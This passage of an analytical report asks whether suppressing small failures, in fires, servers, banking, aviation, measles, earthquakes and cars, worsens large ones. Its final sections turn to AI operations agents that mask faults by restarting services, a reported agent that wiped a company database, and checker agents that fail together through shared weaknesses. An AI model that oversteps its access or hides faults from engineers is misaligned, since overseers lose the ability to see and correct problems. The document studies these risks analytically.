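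The studies also use different measures of how often fires reach treated land, so their figures are not directly comparable. Strabo and colleagues count a treatment if a fire touches any part of it, and they put the ten-year chance of that at 25% for small treatments and 70% for large ones. The 7% from Kreider and colleagues is the proportion of treated land that burns.

### Escaped burns and the fall in burning

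Prescribed burns sometimes escape. Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California*, found 310 escapes between 1991 and 2020, more than half of them on cropland. Only three burned more than 5,000 acres. Dividing the escapes by the 4,679 burns on record gives 6.6%, which overstates the escape rate because nobody systematically records private burns that go as planned. The Forest Service puts the rate for its own burns at 0.16%, or about seven escapes a year across the country.

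The average escaped burn is a poor guide to the danger because a few escapes do most of the damage. In 2022, two escaped burns in New Mexico merged into a fire of about 340,000 acres, about 32 times the size of the biggest Californian escape in those 30 years. Crews had lit one of them in January, and it flared up again in April. The Forest Service then suspended all prescribed burning while it reviewed its programme, which delayed work that might have prevented other large fires.

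Burning has since declined for other reasons. Eisner (2026) reports in *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* that in 2025 the Forest Service burned about half as many acres as in either of the two previous years and lost more than 5,000 staff. In 2026, new grant conditions delayed money for burning by states and private groups, and the return to full suppression came with new limits on burning during the fire season. The decline means less smoke and fewer escaped burns now, but the effect of the added fuel on fire severity could take years to appear.

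### Switching off servers that people are using

Netflix popularised the practice of causing software failures on purpose. After it began moving its service to rented computers in Amazon's data centres, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random during working hours. This gives engineers a reason to build services that survive the loss of a server, and if a service does fail, they are at work to fix it.

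This practice grew into "chaos engineering", in which engineers run each failure as an experiment:

1. Define normal behaviour by something customers would notice. Netflix used the number of videos starting each second.
2. Predict that this number will stay the same despite a particular fault.
3. Inject the fault, for example by cutting off a database or delaying its replies.
4. Limit the damage by exposing only a few customers and stopping the experiment if the number drops.

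The office generator breaks down unnoticed once in 20 years. With power cuts only once a decade and no tests, it is broken about a third of the time. If staff switch off the mains for a minute each month and repair any fault at once, that falls to about 0.2%. The tests let staff find faults as frequent power cuts once did, while the office keeps its reliable power supply.

Chubby is a Google service that helps programs on many computers coordinate. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes how the global version failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. When it did fail, customers noticed. The engineers therefore began taking it down on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not used up the downtime its target allowed.

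Suppose the target is 99.99% availability, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If Chubby has been down for only three minutes that quarter, the engineers can switch it off for up to ten more. A team that depends on it too heavily then finds out within months, which helps stop exposure from growing unnoticed.

Evidence that these methods reduce large outages comes mostly from the companies that use them. Netflix said that practising for the loss of a whole Amazon region helped it avoid serious disruption when part of Amazon's service failed in September 2015. Google's account of Chubby doesn't compare outages before and after the change. A 2021 survey by Gremlin, which sells fault-injection software, found higher availability among teams that experimented often, but this may be because well-run teams tend both to experiment more and to have higher availability.

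There is better evidence that small faults can reveal the causes of large failures. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used distributed systems, 48 of them catastrophic. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a minor error and then handled it badly, and in 58%, simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault. These figures don't show how many outages companies have avoided by running such tests.

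### How a bank stress test works

A stress test starts with an imagined recession, including figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices. Models use these figures to estimate each bank's losses.

Suppose a bank has risk-adjusted assets of 1,000 and capital of 85. In the stress-test scenario, it loses 60 on loans and 15 on trading but earns 35, so its capital falls by 40, from 85 to 45. That is 4.5% of its risk-adjusted assets, the basic US minimum. The bank must also set aside a year's planned dividends, say 5, so it needs capital of 90 before any recession begins. It is 5 short, and it faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it closes the gap.

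In 2009, US regulators tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere. That promise made the results credible, but it also makes it hard to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the promise.

Later tests seem to have made the largest banks more cautious. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. In 2020, Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that tested banks moved small-business lending away from riskier areas, but smaller banks filled the gap and total credit did not fall. Some of the risk may therefore have moved to banks outside the tests.

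### Why earlier tests missed the crisis

Banks ran their own stress tests before 2007, but often based them on the calm years just past. In 2009, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England recounted one banker's explanation that banks didn't test severe scenarios because, in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in anyway. Moral hazard had therefore made the stress tests less severe, in addition to weakening the banks themselves.

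The US government also stress-tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed home loans, using a method published in a regulation. It had to take control of both in September 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later identified two main faults in the test. The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

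A severe scenario can also test for the wrong danger. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test combined a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero. The next year, rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank was not due for its first test until 2024, but that scenario would not have exposed its main weakness anyway.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in detail and invite comments on each year's scenarios. Banks could then challenge mistakes and plan ahead, but they could also favour whatever assets count as safe in the models. If they all did so, they would become more likely to fail together. Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, voted against the proposal. In February 2026 the Fed kept existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first revise the models using the comments.

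### When a deliberate failure is worth causing

The harm from a deliberate failure has to stay within limits. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Even a small chance of such an outcome can outweigh the benefit of a test. If a monthly test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster it is meant to prevent, it adds about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the original risk was 1% a year, the test would do more harm than good even if it eliminated that risk.

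Causing a small failure helps only if it also has something in common with the large one. Switching off servers one at a time cannot reveal a faulty update that will reach all of them at once. Burning shrubland does little to limit fires that strong winds can drive through young brush.

Someone has to act on the result of a deliberate small failure, unless the failure itself removes the danger, as a controlled burn removes fuel. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

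## When preventing small failures also prevents large ones

Over the past two decades, commercial jets have had fewer minor accidents per flight and also fewer fatal ones. That could not happen if preventing small failures always made large ones worse. The general claim depends on several premises, any of which can be false:

- Small events discharge much of whatever feeds the large ones.
- Nothing else discharges it.
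- Measures that prevent small events do much less to prevent large ones.
- People respond to greater safety by taking on enough extra risk to cancel the benefit.

An argument from accumulation depends on the two premises about discharge, while an argument from behaviour depends on the premise about extra risk. Both usually also depend on suppression working less well against large events than against small ones. The claim fails in aviation because this condition doesn't hold there.

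### Fewer accidents and fewer deadly ones

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the decade to 2025 with the decade before. The accident rate per million departures fell by 35%, and the fatal accident rate fell by 60%. In the past ten years, 10% of jet accidents were fatal, compared with 29% of all jet accidents since 1959.

These figures leave out the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, because officials had not yet assigned it to a category. Including it would raise the decade's fatal accidents from 31 to 32 and deaths on board from 1,115 to 1,356.

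The airlines' trade association also reports a long decline in the rate of fatal accidents, from one for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025 (IATA, 2026). There were eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with a five-year average of six. With that average, chance alone would produce eight or more in about a quarter of years, so the 2025 count is not evidence of a reversal.

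Two crashes caused more than 77% of the 394 onboard deaths in 2025, so a few large events can account for most of the harm even as they become rarer.

Fatal accidents could fall faster because many precautions target them directly. Loss of control in flight is a leading cause of deaths, and IATA counted no such accidents in 2025. IATA also found that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. Removing those obstacles makes deaths less likely when a plane runs off the runway, even if planes do so just as often. Near-miss reports and data from routine flights now give airlines some of the information they once got from accidents.

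This shows that a system can suppress small failures for decades without having more large ones. It doesn't prove that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones, since better aircraft and training could reduce both.

### Smallpox, measles and the honeymoon period

An outbreak needs people the virus can infect. Infection reduces their number by making survivors immune, and vaccination does the same without the illness. In the sandpile model, this corresponds to removing sand without causing an avalanche.

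Vaccination ended smallpox, whose last natural case was in 1977. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today are susceptible. This has not led to an outbreak because the virus no longer circulates. An escape from a laboratory could still do great harm, but that risk is remote, whereas smallpox killed many people every year before the vaccination campaign.

Measles still circulates, and one case would infect about 15 people if everyone were susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if more than one person in 15, or 6.7% of the population, is susceptible. Vaccination that protects 95% of each generation keeps the susceptible share below that threshold, but if it protects only 80%, the share can slowly rise towards 20%.

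Epidemiologists use the term "honeymoon" period for the quiet years before there are enough susceptible people for a measles epidemic. *A 'post-honeymoon' measles epidemic in Burundi* explains that before vaccination almost everyone caught measles, so yearly infections roughly matched births. A city of a million people with 20,000 births a year would have had about 20,000 infections a year, or 400,000 in 20 years.

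A vaccination campaign then cuts the number of susceptible people to 27,000, and from then on vaccination protects 80% of newborns. The other 4,000 newborns each year grow up without catching measles, because it has become rare. After ten years there are 67,000 susceptible people, enough for an outbreak. If the virus takes another ten years to arrive, there are 107,000, and a standard epidemic model predicts that about 69,000 of them will catch it.

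The tail claim is true here because the new outbreak is larger than any before it. Measles used to come in roughly two-year cycles, with about 40,000 infections in each. But the city has had 83% fewer infections over the 20 years, so the loss claim would be true only if each infection did almost six times as much harm as before.

Real outbreaks have followed this pattern. Burundi had one in 1988–89 despite fairly good vaccine coverage, and the United States had one seven years after vaccination began. *Towards the endgame and beyond* adds Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009. It also notes that people see less risk when cases are rare, even as the growing number of susceptible people makes a major outbreak more likely. Health services can end the build-up by vaccinating the people they missed. According to *Measles outbreak risk in Pakistan*, this can prevent many cases even after an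 outbreak has begun, though organising a campaign took about two months in Malawi in 2010.

Keeping infected people away also prevents cases, but it makes nobody immune. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Saudi Arabia closed its borders and restricted the pilgrimage to Mecca, and measles almost disappeared. *Measles in the Post-COVID Era* reports an annual average of 19.7 cases per million people before the pandemic and a peak of 67.8 in 2023. Two years without measles would have postponed about 39 cases per million, but 2023 had 48 more than the pre-pandemic average, so postponed infections alone probably do not explain the peak. Missed vaccinations and returning pilgrims may also have contributed.

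### Why small earthquakes don't prevent large ones

Earthquakes fit the accumulation argument less well than they seem to. Strain builds up as the plates of the earth's crust push past each other, and earthquakes release it, but small ones release too little to matter much.

The energy of an earthquake is proportional to 10^(1.5M), where M is its magnitude. Each extra unit of magnitude therefore means about 32 times as much energy. But as USGS's *Earthquake Facts & Earthquake Fantasy* explains, each step down in magnitude brings only about ten times as many earthquakes. (USGS is the US Geological Survey.)

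| Magnitude | Typical number for each magnitude 6 | Number needed to match its energy | Energy released, compared with one magnitude 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 32% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 3% |

If we extend the table to lower magnitudes, all the smaller earthquakes together release less than half the energy of one magnitude 6 earthquake. If someone could stop every earthquake of magnitude 3 or below, the larger ones would have to release only about 3% more energy to make up for it.

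Setting off small earthquakes on purpose would not work either. Macmillan's *Can Earthquakes Be Controlled?* calculates that a million magnitude 4 earthquakes would produce as much movement along a fault as one of magnitude 8. At one a day, that would take more than 2,700 years. Nobody could control their size, because small and large earthquakes start the same way, according to USGS's *Can we use explosives to cause small earthquakes*.

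Pumping fluid deep underground can trigger earthquakes, including damaging ones. The central and eastern United States averaged 21 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year between 1973 and 2008, but had 659 in 2014. In several places, the increase coincided with the disposal of wastewater in deep wells.

In other systems too, an investigator needs to know how much of a build-up the small events would have removed before blaming suppression for it. In southern California's chaparral, for example, firefighting does not seem to have reduced the total area burned, so it is unlikely to have left extra fuel.

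### Safer cars and riskier driving

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when something makes an activity safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had cancelled the benefit of America's first car safety rules. The rules' requirements included seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says the rules seemed to cause more accidents but made them less harmful, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged.

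Suppose safety equipment halves the chance that a crash kills someone, on roads where crashes used to kill 100 people a year.

| Number of crashes afterwards | Deaths per year | Effect of riskier driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | None |
| 20% more | 60 | Partial offset, with a fifth of the benefit lost |
| Twice as many | 100 | Complete offset |
| 2.5 times as many | 125 | Reversal |

Peltzman reported that changes in drivers' behaviour completely offset the equipment's safety benefit, but not that they increased total deaths. Even a small behavioural response would confirm that risk compensation exists, but in this example crashes would have to more than double before the equipment increased deaths. A rise in crashes also endangers pedestrians, whom seat belts and padding do not protect.

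Peltzman now calls the study "primitive" and says the remaining debate is about the size of the offset. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper critical of the idea of risk compensation, says later work has proved the results wrong. Airbags may be a less favourable case than seat belts, since riskier driving appears to have offset their initial benefit.

Some evidence suggests that drivers compensate for newer safety technology by taking more risks. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national data from Israel and found that cars with any of three driver-assistance systems received more speeding tickets. However, people who already drive fast may be more likely to install such systems, and more tickets don't necessarily mean more crashes. The paper also reviews earlier research on bicycle helmets. In some experiments, men rode faster when they wore one,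 but a meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries overall.

In the United States, cars with features such as automatic emergency braking have significantly fewer insurance claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Their drivers may be more careful to begin with, so this comparison doesn't measure the offset either. But Axios also reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from about 5.5 in 1966. Better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws contributed to that decline, but it would still be hard to explain if drivers regularly cancelled out each safety improvement.

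Rules can also limit how much people respond to protection. Builders face restrictions on mapped American floodplains, and developed land has grown more slowly there than outside them.

### Errors that make the claim look stronger

People often wrongly assume that if a few large failures cause most of the harm, large failures must have become worse. For example, two crashes caused most of 2025's aviation deaths, and people might conclude from this that safety measures had made crashes worse.

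Studying only places that had a disaster is also misleading. Suppose 900 towns have levees, each with a 1% chance of a disastrous flood in a decade, and 100 similar towns have no levees, each with a 3% chance. On average, nine towns with levees and three without would have a disastrous flood. An investigator who studied only those 12 towns would find levees in three quarters of them, even though levees had cut the risk by two thirds.

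A quiet period is weak evidence of safety, not of hidden danger. Suppose a fragile system has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster, and a sound one has a 99% chance. If a system is equally likely to be either kind, a quiet decade lowers the chance that it is fragile from 50% to about 48%. Someone who thinks the danger has grown needs other evidence, such as a rise in the number of people susceptible to measles.

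### Hirschman's perversity thesis

Another reason for suspicion, given by the economist Albert Hirschman, is that people have claimed for centuries that reforms backfire. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) called this the "perversity thesis" and traced it through attacks on the French Revolution, voting rights and welfare. The lecture became part of his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, which separates perversity from "futility", the claim that a reform achieves nothing. Sunstein (2022) points out in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* that Peltzman's finding was one of futility.

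Hirschman thought the argument appealed to people partly because it is simple and surprising. It also lets critics oppose a popular reform without opposing its goal, and makes them feel cleverer than the reformers. He cited a 1936 Colombian land reform as an example of a false alarm. According to most local accounts, it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. After checking the historical record, Hirschman concluded that the law had done considerable good.

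Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but thought that side effects usually cancel only part of the benefit. One reason was that governments make policy in repeated small steps, so they can notice a harmful effect and correct it. This reasoning is much weaker for rare disasters. A government can see within a few years whether a welfare payment is discouraging work, but a levee may stand for 50 years before anyone learns how much damage its failure would do.

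In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) reply to Sunstein that arguing a measure backfires is not reactionary if the argument is true, and that ignoring it would be wishful thinking. A critic's motive also doesn't show that the criticism is false. Sunstein accepts that evidence sometimes supports such claims and wants researchers to test them. One claim they could test is that automatic enrolment in pension plans backfires. It brings in more savers, but if the standard contribution is low, some people may save less than they would have chosen to, and total savings could fall.

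Hirschman later advised reformers to look for possible harm without trying to imagine every way a policy could go wrong. In The American Prospect, he wrote that being able to picture a perverse reaction is a poor guide to how likely it is. He also warned reformers against claiming that disaster will follow if society rejects their proposals. People who see hidden fragility in every calm system can make the same mistake.

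### Conditions that would make large events worse

The claim can be tested if its supporters say in advance where they expect it to hold. Suppressing small failures is most likely to make large ones worse under the following conditions.

| Condition | What to measure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small events discharge a stock, and nothing else does | The stock before and after suppression begins, and how much each outlet removes | The stock stays level, or small events never discharged much of it |
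| Suppression fails under severe conditions | How often it succeeds in mild and in severe conditions | It stops severe events about as often as mild ones |
| Exposure or risk-taking responds strongly | Growth in protected places, compared with similar unprotected ones | The growth is too small to cancel the benefit of protection |
| Nothing replaces the information that small failures provided | The faults that tests, inspections and near-miss reports find | They find the faults that small failures used to reveal |

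Suppression that fails in severe events does not by itself make them worse, because removing only the small events leaves the severe ones unchanged. The other conditions may do little harm if suppression still works in severe events. Regulation can also weaken those conditions. Bank failures in the United States stayed rare for decades after deposit insurance began, even though insurance gives banks a reason to take more risk.

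A fair test would set in advance the places to study, the definition of a large event and a deadline. Measles suits such a test because researchers can estimate both how many people are susceptible and the level at which that number becomes dangerous. Wallinga, Heijne and Kretzschmar (2005), in *A Measles Epidemic Threshold in a Highly Vaccinated Population*, estimated the susceptible share of the population at the start of each epidemic year and compared it with the proportion who then caught the disease. An equivalent forest study would measure the fuel each spring and compare it with how severely the forest burned that summer, allowing for the weather.

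## Whether AI-run operations could hide growing fragility

Companies and public agencies now use AI to catch small failures in websites, hospitals and forests, sometimes before people notice them. The worry that this could hide a growing danger predates these AI systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Suppose a leak in a water pipe slowly grows, and a controller runs the pump faster to keep the pressure steady. The gauge looks normal until the pump reaches full speed, and then the pressure drops. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail in ways people can see.

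### Restarts that leave the fault in place

Restarting software can have the same effect as speeding up the pump. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of a payment service that keeps data in memory and never deletes it. As the memory fills, payments slow down and the checkout page sends them again, which adds to the load. A restart empties the memory and restores the speed for a while, but only going back to the previous version removes the fault.

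Suppose the service runs as ten identical copies and needs six of them to handle normal traffic. Each copy's memory fills after a certain number of payments, and an AI agent then restarts that copy, which takes five minutes. At first, the agent restarts one of the ten copies each hour. Later versions of the service store more data per payment, so restarts become more frequent.

| Restarts per hour | Copies out of service, on average | Extra traffic the service could handle |
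|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 64% |
| 12 | 1 | 43% |
| 24 | 2 | 25% |
| 36 | 3 | 11% |
| 48 | 4 | None |

In the first four rows, customers notice almost nothing as long as traffic is normal. But at 24 restarts an hour, a busy day with 30% more payments leaves too few copies running. Payments then time out, the checkout page resends them, and the extra load fills the memory sooner, until restarts can no longer keep up. Without automatic restarts, the service would have slowed down about ten hours after the first faulty version, and an engineer would probably have restored the previous version.

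A brief outage would not have repaired the code by itself, so the danger here comes from lost information rather than accumulation. The restarts do harm only if nobody investigates why they are happening. An agent that alerted an engineer after repairing the same fault three times would give much the same warning as an outage.

Automatic restarts are an old practice, but AI agents apply them to problems that used to need an engineer. *SREGym* (2026) tested several agents on 90 simulated failures. Restarts made up 29–40% of the changes that two of the agents made. Agents still fixed the problem in 22–62% of the cases where their first diagnosis was wrong.

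The test counted a repair only if the fault was gone, so those repairs did not leave hidden faults behind. Some agents kept trying until they found the real cause. Others recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding why it worked, so an engineer who relied on their diagnosis would have been wrong about the cause.

The agents did worse on harder problems. Claude Code, a coding agent, both diagnosed and repaired 61% of failures taken from earlier tests but only 28% of new types. The new types included self-sustaining collapses like the one in the payment example. These collapses had two causes acting together, and no agent identified both. The test used models from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. If the pattern persists, though, automatic repair would be selective, removing mostly the easy failures.

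These tests are too short to show whether faults build up behind the repairs. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer one, with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent that found the cause of every fault but repaired none would have scored 67. But the test removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it. A version that left faults in place for weeks could test for masking directly.

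### AI agents and outages in 2026

Few published systems have the authority to hide faults in this way. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advise engineers, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes within strict limits. The researchers found no controlled test of either of those two systems' results in a live service.

Commercial practice may be moving faster. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents are helping small teams find root causes and patch faster. Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to every alert and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem, and he has founded a company based on this idea. Hochstein (2026) replies in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that AI agents may be the most complex software people have ever built. Using them to control other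 software therefore adds a new source of failure.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes how an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. The incident shows that an agent can cause a serious failure, but it doesn't show that agents had been hiding one.

In November 2026, a rapid series of outages locked Americans out of bank accounts and kept them from boarding flights. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) judges that the outages were probably unconnected, but that the weaknesses they revealed might be related. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Haranas (2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. These immediate causes don't show whether automatic repairs had hidden any of the bugs beforehand. Investigators would need the repair logs from the months before each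 outage to find out.

### Spare capacity that looks unused

The payment service's four spare copies cost money and, according to past data, are hardly ever needed. An AI system told to cut costs might therefore remove two of them. The service would then fail in normal traffic at 24 restarts an hour instead of 48. Rasmussen described this movement towards the accident boundary, but here software makes the cuts instead of managers.

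The mechanism requires an optimizer that judges how much capacity is needed by past use, which is a poor guide to rare peaks. If each year is much like the last, there is a one in four chance that next year's highest demand will exceed the highest of the past three years. Even with capacity 10% above that record, the chance of demand exceeding it is still about 22% if demand follows a power law with an exponent of 3. According to Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, the US Government Accountability Office warns that AI may also predict extreme wildfires poorly because there are so few to learn from.

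The evidence for this mechanism comes from human decisions, such as Alaska Airlines' longer greasing intervals, rather than from AI systems. Software can also reduce the need for idle capacity by renting more servers within minutes when demand rises. That works well when one company is busy, but it may fail when a large outage means many companies need spare servers at once. A company can guard against this by simulating such an outage, measuring how much capacity it needs, and preventing the optimizer from cutting capacity below that amount.

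### Skills that people no longer practise

Bainbridge also observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But someone who rarely runs a process by hand gradually loses the skill to do so. Tane's proposal could have this effect, since engineers would see only the problems that an agent had already failed to solve. Bainbridge added that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

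Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

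The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the tool available. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

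However, the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Consistent with this, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI switched on, although chance could explain the difference from the earlier rate of 28.4%. But the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

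Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The doctors may have hurried because they had nearly twice as many patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

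The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per procedure in both periods, but there were too few to rule out a substantial change.

A real loss of skill doesn't necessarily leave patients worse off. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If unaided detection falls by 6 points, patients still gain overall if AI is used in more than about 43% of procedures. But the trials may overstate the gain if doctors in their comparison groups had already become worse at working without AI. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was below the original rate, so no amount of AI use would have made up for the fall.

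The tail claim would be true if the AI failed at every hospital on the same day, because doctors would then find fewer growths than if they had never used it. Most colonoscopies can wait a day, though. The same loss of skill would be more dangerous among power grid operators, who would have to take over immediately.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, applies the masking argument to whole firms but offers no new data. Rohde argues that AI produces work that looks good enough to replace skilled people, so firms hire and train fewer of them, and managers notice the lost skills only when something unusual goes wrong. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly warns that organisations can formally keep human oversight while losing the ability to scrutinise what an AI recommends. Both outcomes depend on nothing replacing the lost practice, and regular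 work with the AI switched off could replace it, as simulators do for pilots.

### Similar models that fail together

If many organisations rely on similar models, one weakness can affect all of them at once. Jon Danielsson, who led the historical study of calm markets and banking crises, and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI in finance could smooth out everyday price movements while making extreme ones more likely. In a crisis, each bank's system has to choose between staying in the market and selling before others do. Systems that learn from similar data and have similar profit goals may choose alike. This calms the market if they all stay, but if they all sell, a crisis that once took days could take minutes.

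AI could amplify a market shock only if firms use similar models, the models react alike, and the firms trade enough to move prices. There is some evidence that firms use similar models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of such suppliers. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. None of these sources found that AI had caused a crash.

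Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *SREGym*, agents of different designs all blamed an application's code for errors that came from a simulated faulty disk, and none proposed checking the disk.

Shared weaknesses also undermine backup safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining AI safety techniques protects people only to the extent that the techniques fail independently. Suppose one agent repairs a service and another checks the repairs, and each makes a serious mistake 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a shared weakness, they fail together about 11 times as often. The checks would still catch most ordinary mistakes,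 so the record could look good until a case exposed that weakness.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) raises the hypothesis that developers who train or tune a system until its visible faults disappear may remove the signs of those faults without fixing them.

### Smoke cameras and the fires they help to stop

AI smoke detection is the clearest physical case because it helps crews put out small fires in forests where researchers have documented a build-up of fuel. Software scans camera images for smoke, a person checks each alert, and the fire service sends a crew. Tracy (2026) reported for PBS that California's network has more than 1,200 cameras and that the company Pano AI has over 1,400 in 17 states. In July 2026, a rocket launched the first three of 50 planned satellites meant to detect new fires anywhere on Earth within 20 minutes.

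California's fire service, Cal Fire, told Tracy that its cameras detect fires before the first emergency call half the time. An Arizona utility puts its average lead at about 45 minutes, according to *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026). If a fire's edge advances at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of time, so a crew that arrives 75 minutes after ignition instead of 120 finds a fire 39% as large.

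In March 2026, a camera detected smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest, and crews held the Diamond Fire to less than 7 acres. Much of that forest is ponderosa pine, so if the fire had burned gently across 1,000 acres, it would have removed fuel that is still there. But in a year of record heat and little snow, the fire might have become severe instead.

Agency policy, not the cameras, determines which fires managers leave alone. Under the federal orders of 2026, crews try to put out every fire, and Cal Fire aims to hold 95% of fires to 10 acres or less. Under these policies, earlier detection mainly reduces the number of fires that escape. Most of the cameras cover remote or thinly populated land, so crews may also put out some fires sooner that nobody had chosen to allow but that would have removed fuel. If agencies went back to managed fire, an early alert could give them more time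 to decide whether to let a fire burn.

Two of the conditions for harmful suppression seem to hold in dry pine forests. Small fires remove fuel there, and the cameras are least useful in extreme winds like those that drove the Los Angeles fires of 2025. But thinning and prescribed burning can also remove fuel.

The prediction that the cameras will lead to larger fires is based on the effects of fire suppression in general, not on evidence about the cameras themselves. Any effect so far must be small, because fuel builds up slowly and Pano AI launched only in 2020.

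### Masking in whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the masking argument to whole societies. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI replaces that work, people could lose influence while strong economic growth makes society look healthy. A government could tax AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, but this may weaken their influence further, because they would rely on money from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

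This argument is about growing dependence, as when people build houses behind a levee, and does not require anyone to suppress small failures. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It also discusses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many small harms from AI wear down institutions and make a collapse more likely. If Kasirzadeh is right, preventing small harms would make a large one less likely.

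Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could make an AI disaster worse by delaying it. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. AI safety measures would have the same effect if failure is certain, if failures are worse when AI is more powerful, and if the measures only postpone the first failure.

Suppose the harm a failure would do doubles every year. A measure that delays the failure by three years makes it eight times as harmful, but expected harm falls if the measure has more than a seven in eight chance of preventing the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become reliable enough, because they depend on fallible people and devices, while AI could become ever more dangerous.

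However, they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, so their argument does not cover small failures. They also say it does not apply to ordinary precautions, such as aircraft maintenance checklists, because these do not obviously make later accidents more harmful.

### How AI could expose hidden faults

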